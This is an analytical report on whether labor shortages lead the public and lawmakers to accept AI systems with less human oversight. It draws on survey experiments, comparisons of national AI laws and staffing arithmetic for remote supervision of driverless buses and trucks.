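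Because researchers can't create a national labor shortage, they can instead test the effect of reading about one by choosing the readers at random. Readers and non-readers will then be similar on average in age, income, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the text. The method is limited because reading about a shortage is different from living through one.

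### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen group of participants about a shortage of night carers, then asking all participants whether a monitoring system should decide which residents need help, with no carer checking its decisions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this, at least in English. A good version would also randomly vary whether a person supervises the system, since hearing about a shortage might make people more willing to accept AI that works under a carer but not AI that works alone.

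The studies closest to this question vary waiting time, which is how patients and claimants often experience a staff shortage. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between two hypothetical screening programs. The programs differed in what the AI did, how accurate it was, who owned it and how long women waited for results.

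The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. An extra day of waiting lowered a program's score by 0.030. Replacing one of the two specialists who read each scan with AI lowered it by 0.300, so people would accept this change if they got their results 0.300 ÷ 0.030 = 10 days sooner. Having AI read the scans with no specialist lowered the score by 1.153, so results would have to come about 38 days sooner. Australian women currently wait about 14 days, so even immediate results would not be enough by themselves.

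Cutting the wait for results from 14 days to two, and making the AI more accurate than all radiologists instead of three-quarters of them, would together add 0.91 to the score. That is less than the 1.153 lost by removing the specialists. These figures are averages, and people differed widely. About 40% cared mostly about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI working alone, while 42% were strongly against AI.

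People were more flexible about welfare claims. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked Americans and Britons whether a public servant or an AI program should decide who gets benefits. They varied how many weeks the AI would save and how many more claims it would wrongly reject. For each week saved, Americans would accept an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrong rejections, and Britons about 5. This is the best evidence that delays make people more willing to let AI make an important decision.

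But welfare claimants, who depend on those decisions, scored about 6 points lower than other people in both countries on a 100-point scale of preference for the AI. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. If a government uses a backlog to justify leaving decisions to AI, much of its support may come from people who aren't waiting for one.

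Dong and colleagues also told some of the Britons that claimants could appeal against an unfair rejection, but this did not change their preferences. Most people in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, however, said that this kind of safeguard would make them trust AI more. Having a person involved from the start does seem to matter in medicine, where American adults were more likely to choose AI when a clinician was present, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*.

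### When the remedy is immigration

Researchers have studied the other remedy for labor shortages, admitting foreign workers, much more. *Countering Public Opposition to Immigration* (Facchini, Margalit and Nakata, 2021) describes an experiment with 10,000 people in Japan in late 2015. To hide the real subject, the researchers asked participants to judge whether short articles would suit high school students. The control group read about Pluto. Most of the others read about a problem that immigrants could ease, such as underfunded pensions, a lack of carers or a shortage of workers in certain industries.

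In the control group, 29% wanted Japan to admit more immigrants. The article on pensions raised this share by 21 percentage points and the one on elder care by 19. The article on labor shortages had the smallest effect, about 12.5 points.

The articles on labor shortages didn't change the views of people who worked in short-staffed industries. Facchini and colleagues think these people probably knew about the shortages already. They also suggest that a shortage may raise these workers' pay, and that immigrants would threaten this advantage. Robots could threaten it too.

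To see whether the effects lasted, the researchers waited 10 to 12 days before asking 3,000 of the participants for their views. By then the effects were 45% to 71% smaller, with the pension article's effect falling from 21 points to 6. They ran this later test only for the articles on ageing, so we don't know whether the effect of reading about labor shortages lasted at all.

Gigante and Gest (2025), in *Gray Area*, found a similar immediate effect among 1,000 Japanese voters in November 2023. About half read a passage that used official statistics on ageing to argue for more immigration, and the rest read nothing. Support for more immigration was 39.2% among the readers and 29% among the others, a difference of about 10 points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly 6 points, so the true effect probably lies between 4 and 16 points.

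The passage raised support by 16 points among city dwellers and 14 points among people under 65. Gigante and Gest write in their introduction that rural and elderly people became less supportive, but their estimates show no effect on either group. The lack of an effect in rural areas is a problem for the claim that shortages make people more accepting, because rural Japan is ageing fastest and expects some of the worst shortages. In follow-up interviews, some people said that a shrinking population made Japan more vulnerable to foreign influence, so the same facts can also make people more cautious.

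The two control groups gave the same answer, 29%, eight years apart. Japan's working-age population shrank throughout that time, but people who hadn't just read about the problem were apparently no keener on immigration. The samples and wording differed, so the comparison is rough.

Another weakness of both experiments as evidence about shortages is that the texts presented immigration as the solution. The researchers therefore measured the effect of hearing about a problem and a remedy together. If an article had described the same lack of carers but presented robots as the solution, it might have raised support for robots instead.

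#### Which workers people would admit

People also seem to consider labor demand when they judge individual migrants. Kawakami, Scotto and colleagues, in *Who Gets In?*, described invented migrants to 646 people in England and 1,501 in Japan and asked whether each migrant should get a work visa. In both countries, people said yes about 70% of the time if the migrant's occupation was in high demand, such as doctor or home care worker. If it was in low demand, such as lawyer or telemarketer, they said yes about 60% of the time in Japan and a little over half the time in England. They approved fruit pickers and carers at least as often as lawyers and office managers.

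But the researchers didn't tell participants which occupations were short of workers, so people may simply think that a carer is more useful than a telemarketer. Scarcity also mattered less when people had to choose between two applicants. In a 2026 experiment described in the Stanford Japan Barometer's *Japanese Public Sets High Bar for Immigrants*, Japanese respondents preferred doctors, engineers and scientists to care workers and construction laborers, even though Japan is very short of workers in both care and construction.

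#### A real shortage and a real vote

*Worker Shortages and Local Immigration Support* (Auer, Gennaro and Rotesi, 2024) examines what happened when Switzerland closed its borders in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Farms that grew spring crops, such as asparagus and strawberries, lost foreign seasonal workers just when they needed them. That September, the Swiss voted on a proposal to limit immigration that was almost identical to one they had narrowly passed in 2014.

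The researchers used each municipality's crops and livestock to predict how many workers it would lack. Farmers had made their plans before they knew the border would close, so the differences in predicted shortages work somewhat like random assignment. Where the shortage was one standard deviation worse, support for limiting immigration was 0.91 percentage points lower. In surveys after the vote, people in harder-hit places were also more likely to describe foreign workers as helping the economy or complementing Swiss workers.

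This is the best evidence that an actual shortage changes political opinion. But the effect was small, and the shortage came from a sudden loss of foreign workers, which made immigration the obvious remedy. In a gradual shortage of drivers or nurses, no particular machine is as obvious a remedy.

### Telling people about automation

According to the claim, people accept machines more readily when they aren't afraid for their jobs. In *The End of Work Is Near, Isn't It?*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tested something close to this by surveying 5,147 working-age people in the United States and Germany. They told a randomly chosen group about research showing that robots hadn't significantly reduced total employment. The group's worry that automation would raise unemployment fell by about 0.15 standard deviations.

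The people who had been most pessimistic calmed down the most, but they wanted as much government intervention as before. Optimists wanted less than before, and people who had been neutral wanted slightly more. A labor shortage might similarly reassure people about jobs without making them want looser rules.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and showed some of them invented political statements. Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A statement about higher productivity and new jobs lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, one about job losses raised it by 6.7, and a balanced one raised it by 4.

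The hopeful statement also made people 3 points less willing to sign a petition about AI, mainly because fewer chose the petition that was pessimistic about the technology. The gloomy statement changed people's opinions more, but it didn't make them more willing to sign. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

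Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that a story about automation did not make Americans want more government action, partly because they thought firms were justified in automating.

Employers may be easier to persuade than voters. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of German tax advisers, information about automation raised plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. However, this result concerns adoption by firms, and the advisers learned about technology rather than a staff shortage.

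All these experiments on automation measured fears, policy views or business plans, not whether people would let a machine do a consequential task unsupervised.

### Do the results for migrants apply to machines?

The findings about immigration probably apply to general support for machines too. The Japanese participants were willing to reconsider immigration when they saw how it could help pensions and elder care, and they would probably judge robots in a similar way. Information about shortages might raise support for robots more than it raises support for immigration, because robots don't raise the same worries about crime or culture.

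The results are much less useful for predicting views on human oversight. A foreign nurse has to qualify, works under the same supervision as her colleagues, and can answer for her mistakes, so admitting more nurses doesn't reduce oversight. Someone who worries that AI will miss a tumor won't be reassured to hear that radiologists are scarce. The Australian women were reluctant to do without a specialist even for much faster results, which suggests that this worry is hard to overcome.

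A similar article would also probably have a smaller effect today. In 2015, 46% of the control group in Facchini and colleagues' experiment didn't know about Japan's labor shortages. Officials and companies have talked about the shortages constantly since then, so fewer people would learn anything new from the article.

### Japan turns against foreign workers

Support in Japan for accepting more foreign workers has fallen over the last two years, although employers still can't fill many jobs. It was 71.8% in April 2024, 62.3% in May 2025 and 58.2% in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Support for More Foreign Workers in Japan Falls below 60 Pct* (2026).

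Other surveys found larger changes. The table shows the share of people opposed to accepting foreign workers or, in the University of Tokyo's survey, to more foreigners settling in Japan. The figures come from Jiji Press, Stanford Japan Barometer, Asia News Network's *Survey finds 59% of Japanese opposed to actively accepting foreign workers* (2025) and Tokyo Weekender.

| Survey | Opposed, earlier survey | Opposed, latest survey |
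| --- | --- | --- |
| Jiji Press | 21.1% (2024) | 33.2% (2026) |
| Yomiuri Shimbun and Waseda University | 46% (2024) | 59% (2025) |
| Stanford Japan Barometer | 35.5% (2022) | 53.4% (2026) |
| University of Tokyo | 35.6% (2024) | 56.3% |

The labor market loosened a little over these years, but hardly enough to explain such a large change. A worsening shortage doesn't explain the earlier rise in support either. South China Morning Post's *More Japanese open to foreign workers as labour crunch bites* reports that 62% of people supported more visas for skilled foreign workers in 2024, up from 44% in 2018. But Japan had 1.61 job openings per applicant in 2018 and 1.25 in 2024, so support was lower when workers were scarcer.

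Politics better explains the recent fall. In Asahi Shimbun's *Japan Has Become Very Cautious About Accepting Foreign Workers in Recent Years*, Kiyoteru Tsutsui, a sociologist who helps run the Stanford survey, attributes the drop to campaigning by parties such as the anti-immigration Sanseito around the upper house election of July 2025. In an experiment by his team, reading that immigration would help the economy raised support for it, but reading that it would threaten public security had the largest and most consistent effect.

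In the Jiji Press poll of May 2026, 85.5% of those who supported accepting more foreign workers cited the labor shortage as a reason. Among opponents, 74% were worried about public security, and 56% thought employers should hire unemployed Japanese people first. A shortage gives people a reason to accept a remedy, but other concerns can outweigh it. A few serious accidents with care robots or driverless buses could similarly reduce support for machines, even during a shortage.

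#### Do people who reject migrants want robots instead?

Japanese approval of AI stayed roughly steady in the Ipsos surveys as support for foreign workers fell. If Japanese people saw machines as the alternative to migrants, approval of AI should have risen. This is weak evidence against the idea, since other events could have hidden an effect, and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) found that telling Americans about technology displacing workers made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. Both groups remained reluctant to restrict the technology itself. This suggests that voters can be more lenient towards machines than towards foreigners, but the participants had been told about job losses, not a labor shortage.

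In Japan, the same people may reject both immigration and AI. Tokyo Weekender reports that people who saw no hope for Japanese society were more likely to turn against foreigners settling there, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation gave economic pessimism as one reason for Japan's gloom about AI. Firms that can't hire migrants may still buy machines, as American farmers did in the 1960s, but they don't need public approval to do so.

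Japan's government hasn't waited for public approval to admit more foreign workers either. Japan had a record 2.57 million foreign workers in October 2025. In January 2026, while public support was falling, the government set a limit of about 1.23 million people for two of its work visa programs through fiscal 2028.

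## Do ageing countries require less human oversight by law?

Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, and its general AI law doesn't require anyone to supervise an AI system, which is consistent with the idea that ageing countries require less human oversight. But South Korea and the European Union are ageing too, and both have passed laws that require companies to have a person oversee AI in many consequential tasks. India has a young population and no general AI law.

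General AI laws cover many occupations at once, so they are a rough test of whether labor shortages lead countries to require less human oversight. But lawmakers had to justify these laws, so we can check whether they cited labor shortages as a reason.

### Japan: guidance without penalties

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), contains no duty of human oversight and no penalties.

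Article 3 of the Act lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of misusing AI, and calls for transparency and "other necessary measures". The government must write guidelines, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, which is the closest the Act comes to placing a binding duty on them. They are also supposed to "endeavor" to make their business more efficient by actively using AI, so the Act comes closer to requiring them to use AI than to supervise it.

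A Japanese company that let software dismiss employees without anyone checking would not break this Act, but a court could still find the dismissals unlawful under labor law. Japan has left human oversight to its older laws and to voluntary guidelines, and has not given AI general permission to act alone.

### South Korea: a duty with a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines this as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loans, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren.

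Article 34, as translated in Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), requires companies that provide such systems to arrange "human management and oversight". They also need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the system's results where that is technically feasible, a policy for protecting users, and records of what they have done. Under the science ministry's more detailed guidelines, a company should decide when and how people will step in, provide ways to detect errors and shut the system down, inspect it regularly, and train staff.

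If a company doesn't do this, the ministry can order it to correct the problem or suspend the system. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly five months' pay for an average employee of a large South Korean company. A firm that couldn't find a qualified supervisor might therefore prefer to pay the fine, which makes the suspension order the more serious threat.

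The South Korean ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

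#### How the ministry shrank the duty

The ministry also narrowed the law through its implementing rules. Its guideline on what counts as high-impact mostly covers systems that work without people, such as fully automated hiring, fully automated water supply and self-driving cars. The ministry said little besides highly autonomous cars currently qualifies. Even those cars, along with self-navigating ships, nuclear facilities and digital medical products, are exempt from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws of their sector.

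This loosens the rules, but it also gives software suppliers a reason to keep people involved. Software that ranks job applicants and leaves the final choice to a manager will usually fall outside the high-impact category. If the software makes the choice itself, it falls inside, and its suppliers have to arrange oversight. However, a manager may approve the software's choices without really looking at them. The suppliers then have no extra duties, even though nobody is properly checking the choices.

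A second problem is who has to supervise. Suppose one company develops hiring software, another resells it, and a retailer uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU's law, the retailer would have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The South Korean ministry places the duties on the developer and the reseller, and treats the retailer as a "user" whom they must protect. Park points out that developers usually have no contact with applicants and no practical way to intervene once a customer is using the system. So the companies legally required to oversee the software may be unable to do so.

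Park, a law professor in Seoul, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later helped to draft proposals for changing the law, so he isn't neutral. His account of this gap is still convincing because it follows from the ministry's own definitions. A presidential council on AI has told the ministry to prepare amendments. Park wants the employer or agency that makes the final decision to supervise systems that affect people's rights, with a person taking part in each decision. For systems that affect safety, he wants developers to monitor the process and step in during emergencies.

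### The European Union: the strictest duty, but not yet

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed definition of human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that sells a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
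- remember that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse its decisions;
- stop it safely with a button or something similar.

Systems that are riskier or act more independently must have more oversight. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this double check for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

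Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers and agencies that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. A labor shortage would cause the most difficulty with the oversight requirement, because the Act has no exception for employers who are short of staff, and a hospital or council that can't recruit qualified people can't lawfully use the system.

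Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, more than ten thousand times the maximum in South Korea.

But none of this is in force yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, for areas such as employment, education, policing and essential services, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU did so because technical standards and guidance were late and the European Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive, but it did not change what the oversight duty requires.

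### India and China

Despite its surplus of workers, India has not adopted strict rules on AI. In guidelines issued in November 2025, which Park quotes, its technology ministry concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. The ministry wants existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields under existing laws. The guidelines' principles include both human oversight and preferring innovation to restraint, but companies aren't penalized for ignoring either. Indian politicians who wanted to protect jobs from machines have opposed particular machines, as Gadkari did with driverless cars.

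China has no general AI law either, and Park thinks it is unlikely to adopt one soon. It regulates particular uses, with rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023), generative AI (2023) and the labeling of AI content (2025). The rules on recommendation algorithms require human oversight in the literal sense, since platforms must have people who can intervene. But this oversight protects the state more than the user, because it is largely meant to ensure that front pages and lists of trending topics show material the authorities approve of.

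The Chinese rule closest to Article 14 is in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. It lets people demand an explanation when a company makes a decision that greatly affects their interests, and refuse to have a machine alone make that decision. The EU has had a similar right since 2018 and South Korea since 2024. Japan and India have no equivalent in their data protection laws. Such a right protects people less than a duty to supervise, because they have to know that a machine made the decision and then object to it. But the EU right already applies, unlike Article 14.

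### The five side by side

The dependency ratios below are rounded estimates for about 2025.

| | Old-age dependency ratio | When must a person be able to step in? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 51 | No general duty | None | Act in force since 2025 |
| European Union | 34 | Whenever a high-risk system is in use | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
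| South Korea | 29 | When a company provides a high-impact system | 30 million won, for ignoring an order | In force; fines mostly deferred |
| China | 22 | When someone objects to a fully automated decision that greatly affects them | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, for serious breaches | In force since 2021 |
| India | 10 | No general duty | None | Guidelines only |

The oldest and youngest populations in the table have the lightest rules, and those in between have stricter ones. The EU has an older population than China and India but does not require less human oversight, which suggests that ageing does not make governments drop it. South Korea is ageing faster than any of the others, so its lawmakers had the most reason to plan for a shortage of supervisors. They still created a duty to supervise, but the ministry then weakened it.

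Five cases can't establish much, but Park's survey of AI laws around the world covers more countries. He divides governments into those that rely mainly on rules for particular sectors and those that have passed or are preparing a general AI law. The first group includes Japan, Switzerland and Britain, which are ageing, and India and Israel, which are much younger. The second is also mixed, with Italy, Spain and South Korea alongside the younger Peru, Mexico, Colombia and Vietnam. The age of a country's population therefore does little to predict which approach its government has chosen. This is only a rough guide to oversight, since a general law needn't make it strict.

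### Did lawmakers mention labor shortages?

If labor shortages shaped Japan's AI law, they should appear among the reasons lawmakers gave for it. The Japanese government argued that the bill was needed because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the technology. Its summary of the finished law, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, sets the goal of making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The Act itself lists efficiency, new industries, international competitiveness and national security as reasons for promoting AI, and contains no reference to labor shortages.

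The labor shortage is one of the most popular arguments for AI in Japan, and the officials who loosened staffing rules for care homes in 2024 cited it openly. Supporters therefore had no reason to avoid mentioning it, though "efficiency" might be a euphemism for the shortage, and some members of parliament may well have raised it in debate.

The argument does appear later, in the second of the AI plans that the Act requires the cabinet to adopt. In that plan, from 2026, the Cabinet Office cited labor shortages and called for rules to suit AI agents. This is the best evidence in Japan for a link between labor shortages and permissive AI rules. It came too late to explain why the 2025 Act was so light, but it may affect what comes next, because the Act requires the government to review its rules as society and the economy change. The plan also calls for people to keep responsibility for decisions.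 In May 2026, the governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* proposed moving the debate from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust", which suggests that the party doesn't simply want less human supervision.

The stated purpose of South Korea's AI law is to protect human rights and dignity, improve people's lives and strengthen national competitiveness. Park describes in detail what each group wanted from the law, and none of the motives he describes involves labor shortages. The science ministry wanted a law quickly and, he argues, wanted authority over a new technology before other ministries got it. Some lawmakers wanted credit for passing one of the first AI laws. The public was worried about other things, such as sexual deepfakes, many of which depicted underage girls. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes these deepfakes as part of the law's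 background.

#### The fight over "allow first, regulate later"

South Korea came close to a much more permissive law. The science ministry's early drafts included the principle that the government should allow AI first and regulate it later. Civic groups, including the Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice, objected, as did Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. In August 2023, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2024, and lawmakers removed the principle from the version they passed that December.

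One critic of the law, a member of parliament who had been a scientist, then proposed postponing it for three years, but the idea failed in committee, and the human rights commission warned against postponement. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that when the ministry published its draft rules, one side called the result "effectively unregulated" and the other called it harmful to competitiveness. After the law took effect, Minbyun and its allies complained that it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. They had wanted outright bans on some uses of AI, as in the EU.

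These groups were arguing with a ministry and companies that wanted a strong AI industry. Their opponents did not argue that South Korea had too few workers to supervise its machines. The unions' dispute with the government over strikes against robots and AI was a separate matter under labor law.

The details of the law don't follow the labor market either. Health care and transport are short of workers, yet both are on South Korea's high-impact list. The ministry granted its exemptions because another law already applied. It also narrowed the rules for hiring software, though large employers such as Hyundai have plenty of applicants.

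### Industry, habit and foreign pressure

The timing suggests that competition over AI matters more than demographics. In early 2024, the Japanese government leaned towards strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. A year later, it chose a law without penalties. The number of job openings per applicant fell slightly in between, so the change doesn't seem to be a response to a worsening labor shortage.

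Other governments moved in the same direction. Canada's AI bill expired in January 2025. That year the Trump administration tried to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, and when the Senate refused, the president ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU proposed its delay in November 2025, after a report by Mario Draghi had warned that heavy digital regulation was holding Europe back. South Korea, which wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, renamed its National AI Committee the "National AI Strategy Committee". By the time the Act took effect, lawmakers had added articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of using AI (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Canada and the United States have much younger populations than Japan, so a shared fear of falling behind explains this shift better than labor shortages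 do.

Habits of government, rather than competition, probably explain why South Korea passed a binding law when Japan didn't. Japanese ministries have long preferred to steer companies with guidance, and companies usually follow it, so the lack of penalties matters less than it would elsewhere. In South Korea, AI policy went to the part of the science ministry that had grown out of the old telecommunications regulator. Park describes how that regulator extended its reach from telephone networks to internet services and online platforms, and sees the AI law as the next step. He adds that South Koreans tend to blame the government after an accident if no law exists to punish those responsible, so officials had reason to pass one.

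Public opinion is a poor explanation for Japan's light rules, because few Japanese people think existing safeguards are good enough.

Trading partners influenced South Korea's Act in opposite directions. Lawmakers modeled it on the EU's, but with lighter duties and smaller fines. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and others, sent the government recommendations in 2021 and 2025. It asked for clearer definitions, no compulsory outside certification and a clearer division of responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their systems. According to Park, the government considered these views carefully because of its alliance with the United States and the risk of a trade dispute. He also thinks South Korea could depart from the EU's model partly because it has strong technology companies of its own to protect. Naver, for example,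 had about 63% of the country's search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%.

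## What happens to supervision when supervisors are scarce?

Human oversight can weaken even if nobody changes their opinion of machines, because employers have to hire people to do the overseeing. A hospital or bus company that can't find enough people to check its machines may keep the same rules but give each machine less attention.

This formula gives the number of people an employer needs:

staff needed = cases × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ minutes one person works

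In a shortage, an employer can't hire more staff. If the existing staff can't work longer hours, the employer has to take on fewer cases, review a smaller share of them, or spend less time on each review. Outsiders are least likely to notice shorter reviews, because the employer can still truthfully report that a person checks every case.

### Watching one bus, three buses or ten

Suppose a town runs 30 driverless buses for 12 hours a day and wants people to watch them all by video. If each hour that one bus drives counts as a case, there are 360 cases a day. A supervisor can watch screens for six hours, or 360 minutes, a day.

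If a supervisor watches one bus at a time, each case takes 60 minutes of her time, and the town needs 360 × 1 × 60 ÷ 360 = 60 supervisors. The town would need just as many people to drive the buses if each drove six hours a day, so remote supervision saves labor only when one person watches several vehicles.

The last column of the table assumes that each bus needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. Cruise, an American robotaxi company, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

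| Buses per supervisor | Supervisors needed | Attention per bus, minutes an hour | Chance that another of her buses needs help at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 6% |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 24% |

In a fleet of 60 buses, going from one bus per supervisor to three reduces the number of supervisors needed by 40. Going from three to ten reduces it by only 14 more and makes it four times as likely that two of a supervisor's buses will need help at once. A snowstorm might stop all ten at the same time.

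If the town can hire only 15 supervisors, each has to watch four buses. The labor market would then set the level of oversight, without anyone having judged that four buses per supervisor is safe.

### Driverless buses in Japan

Japan changed its Road Traffic Act in 2022 to let vehicles operate without a human driver, under a permit system that took effect in April 2023. The system covers Level 4 automation, in which a system does all the driving within a limited area and under set conditions. The vehicle needs separate approval under safety standards that also cover the automated driving equipment, according to City-Yuwa's *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025).

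The law still requires a human supervisor, either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring station, but she doesn't have to be ready to take the wheel. According to SIP-adus, a Japanese government research program on automated driving, the law allows only vehicles that can stop themselves safely. The supervisor has to make sure the monitoring equipment works and end the trip if it fails. After an accident, she has to call the emergency services and send someone to the scene.

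The law also makes supervisors easier to find. The draft rules required a supervisor who was not blind or deaf and could use the monitoring system, but did not explicitly require a driver's license, according to an article on Legal 500. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, expects automated public transport to need fewer qualified drivers, and openly gives the driver shortage as a reason for replacing drivers with more distant oversight.

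The rules set no fixed limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. The best-known example of one person supervising several is in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture where small driverless vehicles follow a wire buried in a path for pedestrians and cyclists. SIP-adus reported that one remote operator controlled three of them in 2021, when the system could still ask a person to take over. The town received Japan's first Level 4 permit on May 11, 2023, and began the service ten days later, according to METI.

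That October, one of the vehicles lightly hit a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the operator stopped the service until the following March while engineers investigated. The camera software had failed to recognize the bicycle. A remote supervisor with three video feeds is unlikely to catch such an error in time, so the vehicle has to be safe enough to drive without her.

#### The cap on overtime

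Some of Japan's driver shortage comes from a law meant to protect drivers. Since April 2024, truck, bus and taxi drivers may work no more than 960 hours of overtime a year. If a company's drivers each used to work 2,000 regular hours and 1,200 hours of overtime, the cap cuts their hours from 3,200 to 2,960, and the company needs about 8% more drivers for the same work. Japanese officials warned that without countermeasures the country would lack 14% of the trucking capacity it needed in 2024 and 34% in 2030.

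Parliament passed the cap in 2018, so lawmakers knew it was coming when they approved driverless vehicles four years later. The cap strengthened the case for automation, but it didn't loosen the supervision rules. Remote supervisors also need rest, and a company that assigns each of them more vehicles instead of hiring more supervisors would weaken oversight without breaking a limit on hours.

#### Slow progress up to late 2026

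Japan still has very few driverless vehicles. The transport ministry proposed a target of 10,000 Level 4 vehicles by 2030, according to Báo Nghệ An's *Japan aims for 10,000 level 4 self-driving cars by 2030* (2025), which cites the newspaper Nikkei. Running all of them at once would require about 3,300 supervisors on duty if each oversaw three vehicles, or 1,000 if each oversaw ten.

Companies are preparing for one person to watch several vehicles. KDDI and its partners were due to begin testing technology in November 2026 to keep video from several buses in Shiojiri steady when the mobile network is busy (Telecompaper's *KDDI to test low-latency technology for remote monitoring of autonomous vehicles*). Kumamoto prefecture hopes to introduce Level 4 buses by the end of fiscal 2027, partly because of a driver shortage (Telecompaper's *Kumamoto Prefecture partners NTT Docomo Business on autonomous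 buses*).

But in most places a driver is still on board. Japan plans to test driverless public buses from fiscal 2027; earlier tests used small vehicles or had a driver present (The Straits Times, *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027*, 2026). Besides the driving, developers have to automate the driver's other duties, such as opening the doors. The American company Waymo and its partners aim to launch driverless taxis in Tokyo in 2027, but their test cars still carried drivers in September 2026 (News On Japan, *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*).

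An accident can stop a project even in a town that badly needs drivers. In November 2026, a self-driving bus hit a wall on its first trip in Kinosaki Onsen, a hot spring resort in the city of Toyooka. More than three weeks later, the city still didn't know when the test would resume (Ziegler, 2026, *Japanischer Thermalbadort muss nach Unfall Testbetrieb mit selbstfahrendem Bus auf unbestimmte Zeit*).

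### American trucks and a disputed shortage

American truck companies also cite a driver shortage, but economists disagree about whether there is one. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, estimated the shortage at a record 80,000 drivers in 2021. In 2019, the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that the market for truck drivers worked much like other markets for manual workers, with people moving into the job when it paid better. Large long-distance carriers often lose most of their drivers within a year, which suggests they have trouble keeping drivers rather than finding people able to drive.

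The government has also reduced the supply of drivers. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) describes a crackdown on "non-domiciled" commercial licenses, which states issue to some foreign drivers. It also cites more than 5,000 deaths a year in accidents involving trucks, so companies can argue for automation on safety grounds even without a driver shortage.

Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017 and, unlike Japan, doesn't require a remote supervisor. The technology company Aurora began hauling freight there without a driver in May 2025. Later that month, it put an observer, which the state didn't require, in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for one.

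California has been more cautious. Its legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The state began allowing tests of such trucks in April 2026, according to *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (Herger, 2026). Aurora and its competitor Kodiak were among the first companies to get approval (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

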